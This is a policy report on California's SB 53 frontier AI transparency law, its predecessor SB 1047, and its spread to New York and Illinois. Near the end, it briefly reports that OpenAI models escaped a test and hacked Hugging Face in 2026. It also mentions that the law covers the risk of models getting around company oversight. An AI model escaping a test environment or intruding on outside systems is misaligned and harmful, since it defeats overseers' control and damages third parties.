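# California's regulation of frontier AI: how far one state's rules reach, and the case for transparency laws

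## Frontier AI and California's route to a transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the United States. The companies it covers sell their models worldwide, so the law raises the questions of how far one state can shape a global industry and whether requiring developers to disclose what they know is a sensible way to start regulating them.

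### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data so that people can use it for many purposes. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. A statute needs a more precise definition, so SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

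The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on a computer. The law also counts steps on whole numbers. The figure is a total over all of training, not a speed. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach it.

Compute serves as a stand-in for capability because the most capable models at any moment tend to be those trained with the most compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained to legislators in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that progress in AI has come mostly from scaling, or putting more resources into training. But training methods become more efficient, so a later model might acquire dangerous abilities with less compute and stay under the threshold.

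The cost of scaling also explains why so few companies do this work. An earlier California bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The committee cited projections that some 2026 models would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023 models. Universities cannot keep up, and a handful of large technology companies dominate the market.

Most American frontier developers are in or around San Francisco. When SB 53 became law, the San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit newsroom, named five Bay Area companies that fell under it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and concluded from the law's thresholds that no others did. It put their combined market value at nearly $5.7 trillion. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said that California had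 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies, but few of those 32 train models using anywhere near 10^26 operations. There are also serious developers elsewhere, and the committee's examples of modern frontier models included one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### States, Congress and preemption

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce between the states, and leaves the rest to the states. States write much of the ordinary law on health, safety and business. Both Congress and the states may legislate on many subjects, but valid federal law overrides state law where they conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or a court can find a state rule invalid because it conflicts with a federal one. State law can also preempt local law, as SB 53 does with rules that California's cities and counties might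 make for frontier developers.

A state can usually regulate a subject on which Congress has passed no law, within limits that courts have drawn from the Constitution. Congress passed no such law on AI during the history that follows. In the summer of 2025, it came close to barring states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

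Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and its requirements went well beyond disclosure.

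The bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training began. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model. Penalties for harm were capped at 10% of the cost of the training run's compute for a first offense and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a run with $100 million of compute. Much of this was direct control, meaning rules that forbid, limit or halt the training or use of a model rather than require information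 about it.

Phillips-Robins and Singer identify the provisions that caused the most trouble. One made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled critical harms. The shutdown requirement alarmed people who work on open-source AI, because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies of a model it has released. The checks on cloud customers raised fears of surveillance and of companies having to give business information to competitors.

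Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress also opposed it, warning that liability would stifle small companies and that developers could go to jail over misuse of their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. In all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition. The Assembly still passed the bill on 28 August 2024, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* records, and the Chamber of Commerce then urged the governor to veto it.

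Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. Newsom also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks, without considering where they were used or whether they handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

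Newsom vetoed the bill but remained open to another state bill. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote in his veto message, especially if Congress failed to act. He also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

### The working group and the new SB 53

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would work out what the state should do instead. This became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Li was a pointed choice because she had vocally opposed SB 1047, had written that it would harm American innovation, and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million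 (Fortune, 2024).

The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify", in which developers disclose how they handle risk and others have the means to check.

Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which at that point protected whistleblowers in AI companies and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. On 9 July he rewrote it based on the report. His press release that day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new duties as putting into law what leading developers had already promised to do voluntarily. The rewritten bill left out most of the provisions that had led to SB 1047's failure: the Board, the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the liability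 for critical harms and the checks on cloud customers.

The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened the bill further on 29 August, and a longer set of amendments did so again on 5 September, a week before the final votes. The table lists the main changes, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the San Francisco Public Press describe them.

| Subject | Before the late amendments | As signed |
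|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the definitions | By the attorney general, through regulation | By the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Reportable if it could create safety risks | Reportable only if death or injury results |
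| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Contractors included | Only employees who work on safety risks |

At least one change broadened the bill instead. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 people to 50 after a hearing in which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener where the original number came from.

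The audits were probably the biggest loss, because independent checking was among the working group's main recommendations. Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing on 10 July, found no audit requirement in the bill, so it seems to have been added and removed in under two months.

Nobody has claimed responsibility for the cuts. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association for large technology companies. When the paper asked who was behind particular edits, the senator's staff said they could not answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns".

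The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless it was amended further. They wanted 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and worried about a state agency holding trade secrets. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state rules. Google took no public position. Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation.

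The bill's supporters included its sponsors, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, along with many labor unions, child-safety groups and AI safety organizations. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to back the bill publicly. In its letter to the committee, the company conceded that federal rules would be better but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. It also argued that, without a legal minimum, competition might lead developers to cut back the safety disclosures they were making voluntarily. Anthropic already published the kind of documents the bill required, so complying would take it less work than it would take a company starting from nothing.

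The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 does little to address the objections to scope in Newsom's 2024 veto message. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that had troubled him, and narrows the scope further by applying its heavier duties only to companies with large revenues. It also makes no distinction between models that control critical infrastructure and models used for low-risk tasks. Business groups objected to the size-based thresholds in September 2025, citing DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful model, and the working group had itself cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The final text responds only by having the Department of Technology advise each year on whether the definitions need to change. The new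 scope is therefore unlikely to be what made the bill acceptable. More likely, it was acceptable because it requires far less of companies, which must publish their own precautions and then follow them. The law also partly meets Newsom's call for evidence, since disclosure produces some.

### The position in late 2026

By the end of 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws for frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from a team led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, credits SB 53 with inspiring both. In 2026 California's legislature also passed another batch of bills in other areas of AI, from chatbots to automated firing decisions. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) surveys them.

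The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years, but as of early December nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced the next round of frontier AI bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists four: AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), SB 27 (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act), SB 11 and SB 13. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, Newsom's successor, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

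## How one state's rules can reach a global industry

A company that has to change its conduct to satisfy California may find it simplest to make the change everywhere, even though California has less than 12% of the American population and its legislature has no authority over Texas or China. Regulatory leverage is a government's power to use its own rules to affect what companies do outside its borders.

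SB 53 could reach beyond California through four channels. The state can set conditions that companies must meet to sell to Californians. It has legal authority over companies with offices and staff in the state, even if their customers live elsewhere. Other states can copy the law and enforce it themselves. Congress or foreign governments can use it as a baseline for their own rules. Each channel can work without the others. A company with no staff in California may still want customers there, and one that left the state completely could face much the same rules in New York.

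### California's market and its AI companies

California's economy grew by 5% in 2025 to $4.25 trillion, or 13.8% of US output, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California's economy leads again, grows another 5% in 2025* (2026). Texas produced $2.904 trillion and New York $2.468 trillion. By early 2026 California's output was running at $4.4 trillion a year, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) ranks its economy fourth in the world. But a company that left the California market would still have access to about 86% of the US economy and to the rest of the world.

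California's share of AI companies is much larger than its share of customers. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he counted 32 of the top 50 AI companies as Californian, and that count has since risen to 33. His office's *Californication of AI?* (2025) specifies that the count covers only privately held companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta, which are also Californian. AIxploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026) also gives 33 for the list Forbes published in April 2026.

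The concentration is even greater when measured by value. Jain (2026) calculated in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* that the San Francisco Bay Area held 91% of the world's private AI market value at the end of 2025. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* found a smaller share in a broader count, with 70 of the 500 most highly capitalized AI firms in the city of San Francisco. Much of the difference comes from a few very valuable companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 regulates those companies, so the higher figure is more relevant to this law.

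### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The California effect is the spread of California's rules beyond the state as companies or other governments adopt them. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, introduced the term in his book *Trading Up* (1995). He argued that trade can raise standards as well as set off the race to the bottom that many people feared, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. If a rich market sets strict rules, outside producers meet them to keep their customers there. Those producers then have a reason to want the same rules at home, because their competitors there have not paid to comply. For example, German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter standards in Europe.

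Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, developed the idea into a theory of the European Union's influence in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford distinguishes companies' voluntary use of EU rules worldwide (the de facto effect) from foreign governments' adoption of those rules as law (the de jure effect). The de facto effect requires five conditions. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate targets that cannot easily move away. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to vary their products or conduct by region, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. When all five hold, a company follows the strictest rules everywhere because one standard costs less than several.

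California only partly meets the market-size condition. The EU's economy is several times larger, and companies can more easily imagine doing without California than without Europe. But AI developers would find doing without California harder than most companies would, because so many of their business customers are technology companies in the state. The California Governor's Office noted that 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024 were in California, compared with 8.8% in Texas and 5.8% in New York.

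Regulatory capacity is weaker. Reports under SB 53 go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue. California is building expertise, and one of the researchers who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie report has since joined Cal OES. But that report concluded that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

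SB 53 does not meet the strictness condition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch" even before the final cuts. The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and officials can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. A developer that complies with the EU's rules has already done most of what California requires, so California's law may not be the reason it publishes a safety framework.

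Frontier developers are only partly mobile. Bradford's typical immovable target is the consumer, who will not emigrate to escape a product standard. A company can move its headquarters with some paperwork, but it is much harder to move several thousand researchers whose families, colleagues and alternative employers are in the Bay Area. In April 2026 the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) quoted a Bloomberg column saying that Elon Musk, after moving a group of Tesla engineers to Texas, had quietly asked Newsom for help moving them back. One anecdote from an interested party proves little, but the concentration of AI companies in one expensive region also suggests that their researchers are hard to move.

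### Why documents spread and product features may not

SB 53 does best on non-divisibility because of the kind of duty it imposes. Many of California's other AI rules concern product features. Under SB 243, a companion chatbot law from the same year, a chatbot must remind known minors every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). A company can detect roughly where a user is and turn the reminders on only in California. If it turns them on everywhere, it does so because that is cheaper, other states have similar laws or it thinks the reminders are a good idea. Forlini suggested that a later California chatbot law could set a national standard (*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, 2026). It might, but that would depend on choices by companies or legislatures,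 since the technology allows separate versions.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to post its frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, on its own website. A regulator in Seoul or a journalist in London can then read the framework as easily as anyone in Sacramento. A developer could try to block readers outside California, but anyone in the state could copy the file and share it.

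Training practices are also hard to confine to one state. A developer typically trains one very expensive base model and serves it to customers everywhere. If a rule affected how the company secured that training run, or what tests it carried out before going further, the company could limit its compliance to California only by training a second model at similar cost. Later adjustments, such as fine-tuning and filtering answers, are much cheaper to vary by region.

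SB 53 mostly requires documents, but it also affects practices, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The law leaves each company to decide what its framework promises. If a company promises to test whether every frontier model could help with biological weapons, it has to run those tests, and customers everywhere get a tested model.

Some of the information California collects stays in the state. Developers send incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use to Cal OES, and both are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may forward incident reports to the federal government, but other outsiders will see only a yearly summary with the names removed.

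### Lessons from car emissions and consumer privacy

Vogel took the name of his theory from California's car emission rules. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but made an exception for California, which had severe smog and had already started regulating. California must obtain a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency for each new set of standards. In 1977, Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. Carmakers therefore faced only two standards, the federal one and California's, and a growing group of states chose California's.

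This arrangement depended on the waiver, and in 2025 Congress passed three resolutions canceling waivers for several of the newest rules, including California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and a group of other states sued the same day. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent agency rule. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the act did not cover waivers.

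SB 53 needs no federal waiver, because Congress has not barred states from regulating AI developers. An unfriendly administration thus has no waiver to revoke. But no federal statute protects California's role in AI as the Clean Air Act did for cars, and Congress could preempt SB 53 by passing an ordinary law. Carmakers could also make a separate version for California more easily than AI developers can with a published framework. For years they built one version for California and another for the other 49 states. States that adopted California's car standards had to copy them exactly, but AI has no equivalent rule, so New York and Illinois were free to change whatever they liked.

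Privacy law offers a closer comparison, at least for disclosure. A 2003 California law required commercial websites that collected personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. Nearly any website might have a visitor from California, and every visitor can see a posted policy, so the requirement in effect covered the whole country. Another California law, which took effect the same year, required companies to tell Californians when someone had stolen their data. In 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker, sent notices to about 35,000 Californians after a breach. After officials elsewhere asked about their own residents, the company notified about 110,000 people outside California. By 2018 every state had a breach notification law.

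The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 had a more mixed record. It gave Californians the right to see the data companies held about them and have it deleted. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers across the United States, but other companies offered them only to Californians, which was easy because their records included addresses. Most states that later passed general privacy laws followed Virginia's version, which businesses preferred. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, technology lobbyists worked to get nearly identical laws through statehouses while Congress did nothing, and many privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they did not let people sue.

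These laws concern people and their data, so a company falls under them if it has a Californian customer or visitor. SB 53 places duties on companies that have trained a large model, regardless of who uses it.

### Three hard cases

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition, which appears in the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, doesn't mention California, so a developer need not have an office, a server or a customer there. On paper, the law therefore applies worldwide. California could enforce it much less widely, and three cases show the practical limits.

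If a San Francisco lab moved its headquarters to Texas, it would still be a frontier developer and would still have to publish its framework and report incidents. California would lose some authority, since a state's courts have their fullest jurisdiction over companies headquartered or incorporated there. But the lab would probably keep a research office in the Bay Area and would almost certainly keep selling to Californians, and either could give California's courts grounds to hear a case related to it. Employees who moved would be the clearest losers, because they would have a weaker claim to the whistleblower protection in California's labor code.

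If the lab closed every California office and cut off every California customer, the state would have little basis for regulating it beyond the wording of its law. Whether California may apply that law to a lab outside the state is a constitutional question. Similar laws in other states matter most in this situation. New York's version covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a Texan lab with customers in Manhattan would still have most of the same duties.

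Suppose a Chinese company with no office in California trains a model above the threshold and posts its weights online for anyone to download. This counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines the term as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. The company would have to publish a basic transparency report and tell Cal OES about critical safety incidents. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue, it would also need a full framework and could face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. A division of a conglomerate such as Alibaba would easily pass that mark, but a startup might not. New York's legislature had wanted to use the cost of computing power instead of revenue. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that this would have covered Chinese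 developers, which generally have lower revenues.

California could do very little even against a large Chinese developer. It might win a judgment but find no assets to collect. It could not threaten the company's sales, because people download the weights for free, and it could not recall the copies. It also could not apply the law to American companies that only run the model for their customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, and California's definition uses the same words. A Chinese developer might still publish a safety framework to reassure customers or to satisfy its own government or the EU, but California would have had little influence on that decision.

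In the last case, a San Francisco lab trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. The lab has no customers for the model, so California's market gives the state no leverage, and Bradford's theory does not apply because it starts from producers who want to sell. But the state does have authority over the lab, its offices and its employees, and SB 53 uses that authority. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. And it must report critical safety incidents even if the model was never released. The public transparency report is the main duty that does not apply, because only deployment triggers it.

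New York could not easily fill the gap if California had no rules on internal use, because New York's law would not cover a model that a lab developed and ran entirely in San Francisco. California can regulate internal use because the labs are within its borders, and other states cannot gain that power by copying its statute. However, California's rules only partly cover a lab that never sells anything. Such a lab may raise billions of dollars from investors, but without revenue it is not a large developer. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to send the summaries, and it would face no civil penalty.

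### How New York and Illinois took over California's text

The New York legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Its definitions differed from SB 53's, and its rules were stricter. But a New York governor can demand changes as a condition of signing a bill, and the legislature then enacts those changes separately as a "chapter amendment". Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text that City & State New York called nearly identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

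They settled on California's text with some additions, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that replaced it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect in January 2027. The table, based on MultiState's comparison, shows how far the amendment moved New York's law toward California's.

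| Subject | New York bill, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | New York law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test besides training compute | Over $100 million in compute costs | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Same as California |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
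| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The copying extended to small details. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists California's four types of critical safety incident and its ten topics for a safety framework, in the same order. It repeats an odd provision that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. Its introductory findings include whole sentences from California's law with a word or two changed. But New York's legislators won back some provisions, such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

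New York Governor Kathy Hochul said the RAISE Act "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the New York law largely by pressing Hochul to match California. Tech:NYC, the trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

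This is close to the reverse of what Vogel described, where a strict jurisdiction leads others to adopt stricter rules. New York's legislature had already passed a bill stricter than SB 53, and California's example gave Governor Hochul and the industry a respectable reason to weaken it. New York still ended up with more regulation than if it had no law, but less than its legislature had voted for.

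Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring annual audits by independent outsiders, which California had dropped from SB 53 and New York from its own bill. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the law firm Akerman, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) still describes the three states as sharing "the same core regulatory template". Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, had argued that SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling, and within seven months Illinois had gone beyond it.

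Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with the EU's data protection law. That is plausible for the published documents, which developers cannot confine to one state, but Dunne offers no data on what developers have done. The Illinois audits will be a better test of this prediction once they begin in 2028, because a company could have an auditor check only what Illinois requires.

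### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this process "reverse federalism": large states pass matching laws that together amount to a national standard, which Congress can later adopt. He told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the industry's success with state privacy laws.

OpenAI did not at first favor state rules, as its 2025 letter to Newsom showed. It changed its mind because Congress was deadlocked and Lehane judged that California, New York and Illinois would regulate anyway. The question, he told Politico, "was what kind." If the states were going to act, OpenAI preferred that they adopt similar rules, centered on disclosure and with little new liability. Lehane also said that a role for government would give the public more confidence in AI.

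In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) lists what the states should have in common: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns them against "mission creep" into national security decisions and highly technical testing, which he wants to leave to federal experts. So OpenAI supports state laws as a route to a national standard, but wants to limit what the states do themselves.

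Critics doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants Congress to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts that funding with Lehane's strategy of seeking matching state laws. Politico reported that the network had spent well over $1 million to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress. The two efforts are easier to reconcile if OpenAI mainly wants a single, predictable set of rules, since either matching state laws or federal preemption could provide one.

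If OpenAI only wanted the weakest possible uniform rules, it would have had no reason to do two things it has done. It endorsed the Illinois bill with the audits in it, which surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to lobby for a bill without audits, copied from the California and New York laws. And in August 2026, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

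The federal part of the plan is so far a draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026. It uses the same main elements as the state laws. If it passed, California's approach would apply nationwide, but California would lose the power to change it during the three-year preemption. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, and it directs the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that serves the law's purposes.

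There is less evidence that California's rules serve as a baseline abroad. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before SB 53 was close to its final form. California has also followed the federal government, taking its threshold of 10^26 operations from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

### Did California lead, or did everyone move together?

Another possible reason the laws are similar is that the same people worked on them. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta argue in their CSIS report that American and European rules "evolved together" between late 2023 and 2025 for this reason. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53 and was vice chair of another group working on the European code.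 Many of the same advocacy organizations, some with the same donors, took part in both places, and the same few companies commented on every draft.

The companies had also adopted many of the practices before any state required them. Twenty of them agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published them voluntarily. On this view, California was one of several places that wrote an existing consensus into law, and the other states would have passed similar laws without it.

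People have continued to move between these institutions. The author notes in the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues show that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI.

CSIS also found that California's final SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", after which New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill moved quickly toward the same narrow disclosure rules. Shared experts and companies can still account for the general idea that developers should publish safety frameworks, but they explain identical sentences much less convincingly. California's threshold of 50 people for a catastrophe, a late change that followed a question at a hearing, then appeared in New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill. Independent drafters with similar views would be unlikely to arrive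 at that number, or at the clause about share prices.

On the content of the rules, the available evidence favors the CSIS account, but further evidence would help settle the matter. Drafts and correspondence from the governors' offices in New York and Illinois could show whether officials turned to SB 53 because California had enacted it or because companies recommended it. Researchers could also compare the frameworks that developers published before and after January 2026. If companies that had published little began publishing much more, while similar companies beyond California's practical reach did not, the law probably made a difference. If both groups changed at the same rate, shared norms or European rules would be the more likely cause.

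The best test of the California effect would be a California rule that the leading developers opposed. So far, the state laws that have spread are ones the industry could accept. Colorado passed a stricter law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, after political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined, according to Akerman. If California tightened SB 53 over the companies' objections and other states followed anyway, that would be strong evidence of a California effect. If other states adopted only the changes that developers had already endorsed, that would suggest that the companies, more than California, set the common standard.

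## What developers must publish, and which developers

A company has duties under SB 53 only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only if it also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The way the law counts computing power and revenue therefore determines which developers must publish their safety practices.

### What counts toward 10^26 operations

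A developer can estimate the compute for a language model before training starts, using a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model's errors. The table applies the formula to two invented models and a real one.

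| Model | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 billion parameters | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 37 billion parameters in use at a time | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and only those 37 billion count in the formula for training compute. Its training used about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold.

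The statute, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. A company that starts a run intending to pass the threshold becomes a frontier developer that day, before it has a finished model.

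The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data with another model or to run a model after release. It also counts only the compute each developer has used itself. A startup that downloads someone else's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and adjusts it with a hundredth as much compute has not used enough to become a frontier developer, even though its product may be just as capable as the original.

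### Developers the tests miss

The EU's lower threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. No California official has an equivalent power, so if a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover it.

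The most obvious gap is efficiently trained models, especially those whose developers release the weights. The law also leaves out specialized models, however large, because a foundation model must have broad training data and be adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on biological sequences would probably not qualify. The legislature acknowledged the first gap in the act's findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

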